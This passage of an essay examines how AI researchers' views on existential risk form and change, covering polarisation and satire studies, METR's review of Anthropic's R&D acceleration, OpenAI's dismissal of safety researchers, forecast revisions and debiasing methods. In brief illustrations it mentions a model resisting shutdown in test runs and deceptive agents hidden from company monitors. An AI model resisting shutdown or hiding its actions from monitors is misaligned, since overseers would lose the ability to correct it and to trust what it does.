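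Republicans who received the offer became more conservative, by about 0.11 standard deviations. That average includes people who ignored the account. For those who followed it and read it closely, the estimate was as high as 0.59. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was small enough that it could be due to chance.

For *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), the economist Ro'ee Levy invited more than 37,000 Facebook users to subscribe to several news outlets, either liberal or conservative. People who were offered outlets from the other side visited more of that side's news and felt a little less hostile to the other party, but their opinions on political issues did not change. Facebook showed people fewer posts from opposing outlets even after they had subscribed, so subscribing to an outlet does not guarantee seeing its posts.

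Piccardi and colleagues cite such conflicting results, with one experiment finding more polarisation and another less, as a reason why the effects of feeds have been hard to establish. But part of the conflict arises because the experiments measured different things. Bail's team measured positions on issues, whereas the softening Levy found was in feelings towards people. Their results conflict only on positions, which hardened among Bail's Republicans but did not change among Levy's participants.

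The choice of messenger may explain that. Politicians and commentators write partly to rally their own supporters, so a month of their posts gives an opponent a lot to resent. News outlets, even slanted ones, mostly report news. For a safety researcher, following the most combative advocate of faster AI on X is close to Bail's setup, while subscribing to Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter is closer to Levy's. Both studies are too different from this situation to prove the point, but starting with the newsletter would do less harm if it turned out to be the wrong choice.

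Later experiments have mostly failed to find this hardening of views. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter showed more than 10,000 people corrections of politicians' false claims on 52 issues. Participants generally moved towards the facts, whatever their politics. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock ran three large survey experiments on contested policies such as gun control and found little sign of backlash. These experiments were short and gave people plain information rather than a stream of posts from people they disliked, so Bail's result could still hold for the situation he studied.

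The closest experimental parallel to researchers' reading habits is a study by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla. During September 2020, they paid regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week instead. The viewers learned about topics Fox had covered less, such as how other countries were handling Covid-19, and some of their opinions changed. Most of the change had faded two months after the payments stopped and they went back to Fox.

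The only comparable test on AI risk is the eight-week adversarial collaboration, in which neither side's views hardened overall. The participants had volunteered to listen to their opponents, which makes backlash less likely than it would be on X.

### Jokes at the other side's expense

In *All Joking Aside* (2007), the communication scholars Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne had students read comedians' material about social issues. Students who found it funny liked the comedian more, read more closely and argued with the message less, which should have made it persuasive. But they also dismissed it as only a joke, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. When the researchers asked again a week later, they found some evidence that the message had gained influence. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect, in which people remember a claim after forgetting why they discounted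 it.

For *The Irony of Satire* (2009), Heather LaMarre, Kristen Landreville and Michael Beam showed 332 people a clip of Stephen Colbert, a comedian who played a pompous conservative television host. Liberals and conservatives found him equally funny, but conservatives were more likely to think that he was only pretending to joke and meant what he said. Liberals took the performance as satire, so each group could come away feeling that he was on its side.

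Humour's average effect on persuasion is small. In a 2018 meta-analysis of 89 studies, Nathan Walter and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.13 between humour and persuasion, which accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation. Humour affected people's knowledge more than their attitudes and had no reliable effect on their behaviour. Most of the studies concerned advertising, health or politics, with audiences who had no professional stake in the subject.

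The podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* is the best-known comic treatment of AI claims. Its hosts, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, read out papers, press releases and news stories about AI and pick them apart, much as the characters in an old television show heckled bad films. Both belong to the AI ethics community, and they regularly target predictions of human extinction. No known study has measured the podcast's effect on the views of AI researchers or anyone else.

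The experiments suggest that a machine-learning researcher who already thinks p(doom) is nonsense would probably enjoy an episode, argue with it little and learn a few facts. The main risk is the sleeper effect. If the hosts joke that a company rigged a benchmark, the listener may laugh without believing it literally, but some weeks later remember only that something was wrong with that benchmark. A safety researcher who listens to keep up with critics faces the same risk, and could easily make the mistake of dismissing the hosts as not serious. Their jokes come with specific complaints, for example that a paper never defines the ability it says it tests. The hosts read from documents that anyone can open, so a listener can check whether a complaint holds up in context.

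The lesson from Colbert also applies to satire that imitates its target more closely. The Center for the Alignment of AI Alignment Centers, a spoof website from 2025, copies the solemn style of AI safety organisations and says it will bring them all into line. Someone who finds the field absurd will read it as an attack on the whole field, while someone who works in it may enjoy it as a joke about how many such centres there are and see no criticism of the research. If both groups share a page like this, that is therefore weak evidence that they agree.

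### Extinction headlines and present harms

Bender and Hanna also argued, in a 2023 essay for *Scientific American*, for focusing on the harm AI does now rather than on end-of-humanity hype. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite the essay as a source of what they call the distraction hypothesis, the testable claim that warnings of extinction draw concern away from present harms such as bias and misinformation.

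Three online experiments in 2024 involved 10,800 people, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. Some participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in subject but not in tone. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

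Extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of present harms. If the headlines distracted people from those harms, the changes should be negative. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

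| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | Study 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Study 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Study 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Study 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Study 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
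| Impact if they happen | Study 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | Study 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are positive. The one negative change, in the second study, is the largest in the table and not quite significant at the usual 0.05 level, but it did not recur in the larger third study. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is fair and more careful than their title. Participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

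The experiments test only part of the critics' complaint, however. People can raise their ratings of both kinds of risk at once, but foundation budgets, ministers' time and newspaper front pages are limited, and the AI ethics community mainly worries about who gets them. An experiment closer to that worry would ask people who allocate such resources to divide a fixed sum between the two kinds of risk.

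The findings apply to researchers only loosely. A researcher who has seen hundreds of headlines and has a settled view would probably react less to another five than the public did. Unlike the public, researchers also have to choose which risks to work on, and a doctoral student who spends four years on deceptive AI can't spend them on biased hiring software. The study is still evidence against the assumption that someone who reads about extinction must care less about discrimination.

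### Paid videos about AI danger

Some organisations now pay to put the case for AI danger in front of large audiences, the Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026. In addition to the paid collaboration that far outdrew its own channel, ControlAI sponsored an episode of *SciShow*, Hank Green's popular science channel on YouTube. The episode had 1.8 million views. One of ControlAI's joint videos is titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The Future of Life Institute, another AI safety nonprofit, had funded 30 projects since starting a digital media programme the year before and, according to its website, planned to spend 100,000 dollars a month.

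The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, California, supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks. Some had made videos about climate change or romance novels. The fellows had to devote 60 percent of their output in that time to AI's effects on society, which could mean lost jobs or catastrophe. Speakers at the closing event advised them to look for stories in research papers and drop the jargon. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic's security team and now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, said he gets strangers' attention by telling them he thinks "we might all die".

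Sponsored videos are common on YouTube and their claims can be true, but a sponsored warning is weaker evidence of the presenter's opinion than an unsponsored one. Green told the newspaper that he takes a range of views on AI seriously, but leans towards thinking that "it's silly to think AI would kill us". A viewer who assumed that this respected science presenter had examined the evidence and become alarmed would have been mistaken.

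Sponsorship can also hide repetition, because one organisation may have paid for the same warning on channels about science, technology and careers. The wider movement also shares a few large donors. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the most influential include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype, both early investors in Anthropic. None of this makes the arguments wrong, and the videos vary a good deal. Several cover the pace of progress or odd behaviour in existing systems and never mention extinction.

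Political action committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to President Trump have also spent money campaigning against regulation and against people they call doomers. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, thinks spending by both camps has polarised the field just when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. This is a version of the distraction argument, but Hoes and Gilardi's ratings don't test it because she is talking about policymakers.

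View counts don't show whether anyone changed their mind. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below lost jobs and damage to relationships. The videos are not aimed at researchers, and at Soares's Harvard talk the newcomers became more worried but the experts did not. If the videos affect the research community, they will probably do so through the people who join it. A student who has watched a few dozen of them before joining a machine-learning department in 2028 will already have a view on extinction, and will choose a supervisor, a reading group and accounts to follow with that view in mind.

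## First-hand accounts from inside AI companies and online communities

Students who enter a machine-learning department with a view on extinction risk from AI may soon leave. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the journalist Jasmine Sun said that about half the cohort of a friend, an AI doctoral student at Berkeley, had decided to graduate early to take jobs at AI companies. Some had chosen their dissertation topics with those jobs in mind. First-hand accounts can capture such decisions and the reasons behind them, which surveys of published authors rarely do, but they come only from people willing to talk.

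### What researchers told Jasmine Sun

Sun lives in San Francisco and writes about the culture of the AI industry. In hour-long conversations, she asked researchers at the leading AI companies, some friends and others strangers, how they thought AI would affect the world. The conversations were off the record, which probably made people more candid but means that nobody else can check what they said.

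She asked them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school. Almost everyone, whatever their politics, said they had no idea. Most people she knows in the industry expect mass job losses within a few years. She also said it was not uncommon for researchers at these companies to put the chance of AI killing everybody at around 10 percent. Their estimates aren't far from those of other AI researchers, since at least 38 percent of those in the AI Impacts survey gave a similar or higher probability to outcomes as bad as extinction.

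Sun said she probably wouldn't build a technology if she believed that about it, so she asked the researchers why they were building it. The more common answer was that the benefits justify the risk. They hoped for cures for all diseases, very cheap goods and a life of leisure paid for by a universal basic income. Many also thought somebody would build superintelligence whatever they did. A worried researcher at Anthropic can reason that if the company dropped out, OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on, so it is better to stay and make the product safer. Some also wanted a financial stake in AI before the upheaval they expected.

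The belief that somebody will build it anyway may be correct, but its popularity inside the companies is poor evidence for it. If staff at all four companies reason this way, all four will keep building even if each would rather stop, and each will see the others' progress as confirmation. People whose pay depends on continuing also have an incentive to believe it.

A few influential people held views that Sun found more troubling. One told her at a conference that he worried less about what happens to humans than about "the monkeys", meaning humans, still being in charge. She doesn't think this view is common in the companies. Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, suspected that some of this was posturing, and Sun agreed that much of the talk about a "permanent underclass" of people who own no share in AI was an edgy joke. But she had met many young workers who took jobs at AI companies because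 they feared ending up in it. A questionnaire that asked people whether they literally expected a permanent underclass would miss those who joke about the idea but still act on it.

Qureshi described a community in which many people live together, read the same books and go to the same parties. Sun thought this insularity explained much of the gap between the industry and the public. Many AI researchers Sun knows look forward to a basic income and endless leisure, while polls find that most Americans want to work. Researchers who know a lot about AI could still be badly informed about what other people want from it.

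The stigma of worrying about AI varies by social circle. Among venture capitalists and start-up founders, Sun said, "doomer" has become a low-status label for someone who opposes progress. The label carries less stigma inside the AI companies, where many people share the worry and where pioneers such as Hinton have made safety research respectable. Journalists mock colleagues who take existential risk seriously, and she said the same belief is low status in policy work. So a researcher who moved from a laboratory to a newsroom could come under pressure to say the opposite of what used to earn approval, without having learned anything new about AI.

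People in the AI safety community also see conformity as a problem among themselves. The 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* disagreed about what mistakes their movement had made, but insularity and too little independent thought were among the most common themes. Other themes were relying too much on theoretical arguments and putting people off with extreme views. Outsiders make the same complaints.

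### Do insiders know something that outsiders don't?

Company staff may hold different views from outsiders because they use models that the public cannot, and they see how quickly each one improves on the last. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the recent acceleration in AI progress shows up only when one counts these unreleased models. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.) On this view, outsiders who dismiss company staff as a bubble are ignoring the people with the most data.

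In an unusual test of this argument, Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and about 15 staff interviews between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI in research. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Their change of mind after seeing Anthropic's data is good evidence that the data contained something outsiders lacked.

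Outsiders could have learned much of this earlier. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 times in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's best estimate from test scores was 1.9 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it included newer unreleased models. METR's 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the two figures hardly differ. Mowshowitz asks why anyone needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying publicly for months.

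Outsiders may have had good reason to discount Anthropic's claims of rapid progress. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and stood to benefit from such claims whether or not they were true. Sun said her editors almost always ask whether a story about AI's abilities is just marketing. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024 after leading a team that helped the company and society prepare for AGI, hoped that working outside the industry would make his warnings more credible. Claims of urgency "are often dismissed as hype when they come from industry", he wrote (Fortune, 2024).

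The marketing explanation fits some of Anthropic's statements badly. METR compared a private version of the company's August 2026 risk report with the public one and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models in use that July was low, but thought the company had plausibly already crossed its own early warning threshold. A company that only wanted to impress investors would have overstated its speed. But a company may have a motive to play down its speed in a document about its own safety limits, so outsiders can't correct for bias by always adjusting its claims in the same direction.

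Insiders' impressions can also be badly off. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. A programmer who writes code 12 times faster may still wait as long for an experiment to finish. Employees who talk mostly to one another could easily confuse individual speedup with company speedup, and a visitor who heard "12 times" at a party would be misled.

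According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic withheld from publication had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to read it, even with full access. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

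Insiders' views may differ from outsiders' because insiders have private information, or because pay, status and shared assumptions influence them. These explanations predict different things, so they are distinguishable in principle. Seeing unreleased models should affect a person's views on how fast AI is improving and how it misbehaves. It is no evidence about whether people would enjoy a life without work, and little evidence about whether a rival would carry on if one company stopped. If insiders differ from outsiders only on the first kind of question, the difference probably comes from private information. Sun's interviews suggest that insiders also have distinctive views on the second kind, which points to shared culture. Both explanations could therefore be right for different beliefs.

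Showing the same evidence to people who start out sceptical would be a stronger test. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it belongs to the broader AI safety community and depends on the companies for access. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster. Anthropic could show the full report in confidence to a few people like Narayanan and Kapoor, or to some of the sceptical superforecasters, and ask for their forecasts before and after. If their forecasts moved as METR's did, the case for private information would be much stronger.

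Another useful test would be to ask researchers to estimate the same risks before joining a company, a year later and a year after leaving. If pay shapes beliefs, their estimates should move back towards the original ones once they have sold their shares. If information shapes beliefs, the estimates should stay the same until the researchers learn something new. The public record has only scattered cases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company, as described in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He was as worried after leaving as before, so money is unlikely to explain his views. But he left because he was worried, so his case reveals little about other researchers, and the same would be true of someone who stayed because they were not worried.

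### When staff disagree

What insiders tell outsiders also depends on the consequences they expect. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that a manager said he was being dismissed for the way he had communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had said or when, and that nothing was put in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He had spent months warning colleagues that they were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, and he believed this was the real reason for his dismissal.

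Balesni gave a similar account, writing that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) also quotes Wang, who thought remaining employees would conclude that anyone who raised concerns "could be next, without being told why".

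OpenAI rejects this explanation. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company gave no further details. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the researchers said they feared that the way the company had communicated about the dismissals had weakened a culture in which staff could disagree openly about safety.

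Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right about why the three were dismissed, but there could be a chilling effect either way. Even if all three broke a rule, colleagues who don't know which rule, or what counts as breaking it, have reason to avoid conversations with outside evaluators, and the careful ones will avoid more of them than the policy requires. Publishing an example of what is and isn't allowed would reduce this effect even if OpenAI was justified. The fears of three people who had just lost their jobs are not enough to show that the effect exists. That would take an anonymous staff survey, or a comparison of how often staff raised concerns or contacted evaluators before and after October.

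Similar complaints from OpenAI go back to at least 2024. Another Fortune (2024) article reported that Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about AGI risks and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Brundage said the limits on what he could publish had become increasingly restrictive. In a later dispute over economic research, the company denied suppressing anything, and a spokesman said it had expanded the work, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. These people describe the same problem over two years, but all of them had left, and employees who found the review process reasonable had little reason to contact a reporter.

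Departures also change what the remaining staff appear to believe. Transformer counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI by May 2024. In a hypothetical company with 100 researchers, 40 of them very worried, the worried share falls from 40 to 27 percent if 20 of the worried and five of the others leave. A staff survey would then show less concern even though nobody had changed their mind, and a new recruit would meet fewer colleagues who thought the work was dangerous. The 20 who left might make the outside community look more alarmed. Both groups could then mistake the change in the people around them for a change in the evidence.

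### Forecasters who changed their minds in 2026

Some forecasters outside the companies publish their estimates, which leaves a dated record of when and why those estimates changed. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has the most detailed record. At the end of December 2025 its members moved their forecasts later, and Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said his own was now "around 2030", as reported in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. By April they had moved their forecasts earlier again.

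*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mostly because of new data. METR had revised its measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and newly tested models had kept up the fast trend, so he now estimated that this length doubles every four months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered the bar for replacing engineers from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one, a judgement based on how much Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

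*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, changed the team's forecasts little but added evidence on how much AI speeds up programmers at the companies and how much money the companies earn. The team made its largest change of the year in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They defined this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without it. They estimated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given under a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

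Other people revised their views that autumn. In October, the writer Benjamin Todd compared his March 2025 forecasts with 18 months of results and found that AI had progressed faster than he predicted (*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). In November, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave three days of talks and warned that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, which presents this as a reaction to METR's report.

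| Month in 2026 | Who | Change | Main evidence named |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Kokotajlo | AI replaces software engineers: late 2029 to mid-2028 | METR's task measurements, and how impressive a new model seemed |
| August | AI Futures Project | Slightly earlier dates | Programmers' speed-up and company revenue |
| October | Todd | Judged his own 2025 forecasts too slow | 18 months of results |
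| November | Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher: about 2030 to 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |
| November | Christiano | AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months | METR's report, by Mowshowitz's account |

The people in the table mainly cite measurements, impressions of a model and another group's conclusions as their reasons. None of them credits an opponent's argument. This fits the results of LEAP and the adversarial collaboration, where events changed forecasts more than debate did.

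The November revisions rest partly on trust in METR's judgement. Lifland and colleagues needed METR's guess that about 80 percent of the current acceleration came from AI to work out their figure of 1.7, and Anthropic had removed most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. Relying on METR seems reasonable, but the alarms that Lifland, Kokotajlo and Christiano raised within a few days of each other amount to little more than one piece of evidence. The AI Futures Project also used several forecasting methods, most of which pointed to 2027 or 2028, but these share inputs too. One extended Anthropic employees' own reports of how much faster they worked, and another extended Anthropic's graph of how much research it had automated.

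METR's estimate has a wide range, and at the low end of 1.3, the same 80 percent share would mean that AI was speeding up progress by only 1.24 times. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In that case, Greenblatt would have been about right, and the dramatic revisions would have been a mistake.

People's reactions to these changes show social pressure. Mowshowitz told readers that anyone who saw no significant chance of superintelligence in 2027 was "making a clear mistake", and that many of those revising their forecasts should have done so months earlier. He also worried that some were now overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Forecasters who read him lose face if they revise late, and those who work among Sun's editors lose face if they revise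 at all, but neither reaction is evidence of how quickly AI is improving.

These revisions mostly concern speed, which is only part of the disagreement about existential risk. Lifland connected the two when he wrote that he feared humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Readers on X then disagreed over what he meant. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" pointed out that some people mean human extinction when they talk about losing control, and others mean a gradual loss of influence. Two people who say they have become more worried may therefore have changed their minds about different things.

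The people who announce a change of mind are also unrepresentative. Suppose 1,000 researchers read METR's report, and 100 become more worried, 50 become less worried and 850 don't change their minds. If 30 percent of the first group, 10 percent of the second and 1 percent of the third post about it, about 43 posts appear, 30 of them from people who are now more worried. Someone reading the posts would think that most researchers had become more worried, when only one in ten had. People also reconstruct their reasons for changing their minds, so someone who credits a report may have been ready to change since a dinner with a friend at one of the companies.

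The AI Futures Project partly avoids the first problem because it plans to publish every quarter, whether or not its views have changed, and it reported the August non-event as well as the November alarm. That makes its record a better guide than a collection of dramatic posts, though it comes from one small team whose members write their updates together.

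## Methods for checking one's own blind spots

An individual researcher can keep the same kind of dated record as the AI Futures Project, covering their reading and their predictions. Philosophers, psychologists and forecasters have proposed many other ways for people to find out what they have missed. Apart from the search for cruxes, nobody seems to have tested these methods on people who work on AI, so the evidence comes mostly from students, paid online participants and volunteer forecasters. Most of the experiments measured whether people changed their minds, which is different from whether their beliefs became more accurate.

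### Counting what one reads

In a source audit, a reader lists everything they read or heard about AI risk in a month, labels each item by community and viewpoint, and counts the labels.

Suppose a safety researcher's list for November has 20 items, of which 10 come from the AI safety community, 5 from general machine-learning papers, 3 from people who see AI as an ordinary technology and 2 from the AI ethics community. The shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1. Their squares add up to 0.345, and one divided by 0.345 is about 2.9, so the researcher's reading is about as spread out as if they had divided it equally among 2.9 communities. The result can range from 1, for reading only one community, to 4, for reading all four equally. Ecologists use the same formula to measure the diversity of species in a forest, and political scientists use it to count the effective number of parties in a parliament.

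The list of labels matters more than the single number, which would fall only from 2.9 to 2.4 if the researcher stopped reading the ethics community. Counting minutes instead of items can also change each community's share. If the two ethics items were 90-minute podcasts and every other item took ten minutes, the figure would be 2.8, almost the same as before, but the ethics community would account for half of the researcher's time and the safety community for 28 percent.

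The labels are also easy to manipulate. If the researcher split the safety community into technical and policy writers, with five items each, the score would rise from 2.9 to 4.5 without any change in what they read. It is better to choose the labels before making the list and keep them the same from month to month.

A high count does not guarantee quality. Someone who reads five items from each of four communities scores a perfect 4 even if all 20 are mocking screenshots. One partial remedy is to mark whether members of the community would consider each item a fair example of their work. A sceptic whose five safety items all came from hostile critics would then find that they had read nothing by the safety community.

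No known experiment has tested whether an audit improves anyone's beliefs, though there is good evidence of the problem it addresses. In *What you see*, the economist Benjamin Enke gave two groups equivalent information, but one group had to infer some of it because it never appeared on the screen. The two groups' estimates differed greatly, and many people did not think of the missing items at all. An audit at least lists the missing communities. In *Selective Information Processing*, a field experiment registered in November 2025, researchers in Germany plan to teach people about this error and about repeated information, then test whether they still make these mistakes. The registration contains no results.

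### Arguing the other side

Telling people to be fair does little to reduce their bias. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had students with firm opinions on capital punishment read studies of whether it deters murder. They told some students to be as unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The second instruction reduced bias more. It also worked better in a separate experiment on how people test their first impressions of someone's personality.

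A researcher can ask of any new result whether they would judge the method the same way if the result had been the opposite. Suppose an evaluator reports that an AI model tried to avoid being shut down in 3 of 100 test runs, and a sceptic objects that the scenario was artificial. The sceptic can imagine that the same test had found no attempts. If they would have cited that result as reassuring, the artificial scenario isn't their real objection. A worried researcher can ask whether they would have dismissed the reassuring result for being artificial. A model that resists 3 percent of the time would still show no attempts in about one in twenty sets of 100 runs, so the two results differ less than they seem to.

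Later evidence is less encouraging. *Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023) tested three techniques, including considering the opposite. It found little evidence that considering the opposite made people less inclined to choose sources they agreed with, and none of the techniques significantly reduced bias in judging evidence. A message about social norms did make people's choice of sources less one-sided. Before the results were known, the journal had reviewed the plan and committed to publishing the study, so its findings deserve at least as much weight as those from 1984.

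Listing reasons one might be wrong can backfire when the list is too long. In *When debiasing backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) asked people to list either two or ten ways a past event could have turned out differently. Those who listed ten became more prone to hindsight bias, the feeling that one knew the outcome all along, presumably because they found the task difficult and concluded that there weren't many alternatives. Someone with a low p(doom) who struggles to write ten reasons for worry could likewise become more confident that the risk is low, so two good reasons are probably enough.

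Another concern is that considering the opposite may work simply by pulling judgements towards the middle. The review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes an account in which people who face two possibilities split the difference between them. That helps when the truth lies in between, but it would make LeCun less accurate if extinction from AI is extremely unlikely.

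A more demanding version of this check requires an audience. The economist Paul Krugman claimed that liberals could explain conservative views but conservatives couldn't explain liberal ones. Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, replied on Econlib (2011) by proposing an "ideological Turing test", modeled on Alan Turing's test in which a computer tries to pass for a human. Caplan would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians.

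A small ideological Turing test for AI risk needs only short texts. A sceptic collects five statements by people with a p(doom) above 50 percent, writes an imitation, and asks a dozen other people who hold that view to pick the fake. If the judges were guessing, the imitation would get two votes on average, and it would get five or more less than 4 percent of the time. Five votes would be a good sign that something in the text revealed it as an imitation. The judges can explain what it was, and their explanations are probably the most useful result because they come from people who hold the view.

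The best test so far is *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025), which had 203 students defend either their own side or the opposite one on issues such as abortion law. Some only wrote their case, and others also debated another student in an anonymous chat. Student judges then decided who had argued best and who was pretending. To win, a participant had to argue best and convince the judges that the view was their own.

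Students who argued for the opposing side shifted their views towards it. Immediately afterwards, those who wrote had shifted by 0.91 standard deviations and those who debated by 0.61, though the abstract gives the second figure as 0.51. About four weeks later, the shifts were 0.73 and 0.50. Those who wrote in defence of their own side hardly changed their views. Writers warmed to their opponents more at first, but only debaters still felt warmer towards them weeks later. The comparison between writing and debating is weak because Gamba and colleagues ran the debates first and the writing sessions afterwards, with only 52 writers.

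The students moved towards whichever side they had to defend, so the shift can't be evidence that they had corrected a mistake. If a sceptic and a worried researcher each spent an afternoon arguing the other's case, they would probably move towards each other whatever the true level of risk. Arguing the other side may still help someone who has never taken it seriously, but a change of mind afterwards is a reason to check the arguments again.

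Students whom the judges rated as convincing and authentic changed their positions no more than the others did, and immediately after the exercise they had changed slightly less. People seem to change their positions because they prepare the arguments, so a researcher who can't find a dozen judges may get much of the effect by working alone and writing a page of arguments.

Caplan thinks the test can also help show which position is right, because a position is less likely to be right if people can explain it correctly and still reject it. This reasoning counts against both sides of the AI risk debate, since in the eight-week adversarial collaboration each side could list the other's main arguments and neither was persuaded. Passing may also reflect a person's history. One reader of Caplan's post pointed out that people with minority views learn the majority's views by living among them,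 and another had been a socialist before becoming a libertarian. Similarly, a safety researcher who trained in an ordinary machine-learning department has an advantage over a colleague there who has never visited the Alignment Forum. Passing therefore suggests that someone has encountered the other side's case, but it is not much of a guide to how fairly they weighed it.

### Looking for a double crux

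Two people who want to learn from a disagreement can also look for its cause together. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, developed a method for this called double crux. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's mind, and a double crux is one that both people share, so its answer would bring one of them round to the other's view. CFAR recommends that the two people define their terms, look for their own cruxes before hearing each other's, compare lists, and then imagine each possible answer to check that it would change their minds.

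Suppose Ana thinks companies should need outside approval before they give AI agents access to the internet, and Ben disagrees. Ana's list of cruxes includes the claim that a company's monitoring would miss an agent that was hiding its actions, while Ben's includes the claim that monitoring would catch it. They make this testable by asking whether the company's monitors would find at least 18 of 20 deceptive agents that an outside team had hidden among 200 ordinary ones. Ana then imagines that the monitors found all 20. If she would still want outside approval, monitoring is not her crux, and they go back to their lists. CFAR counts the exercise a success once both people accept the same if-then statements, even if no one has run the test.

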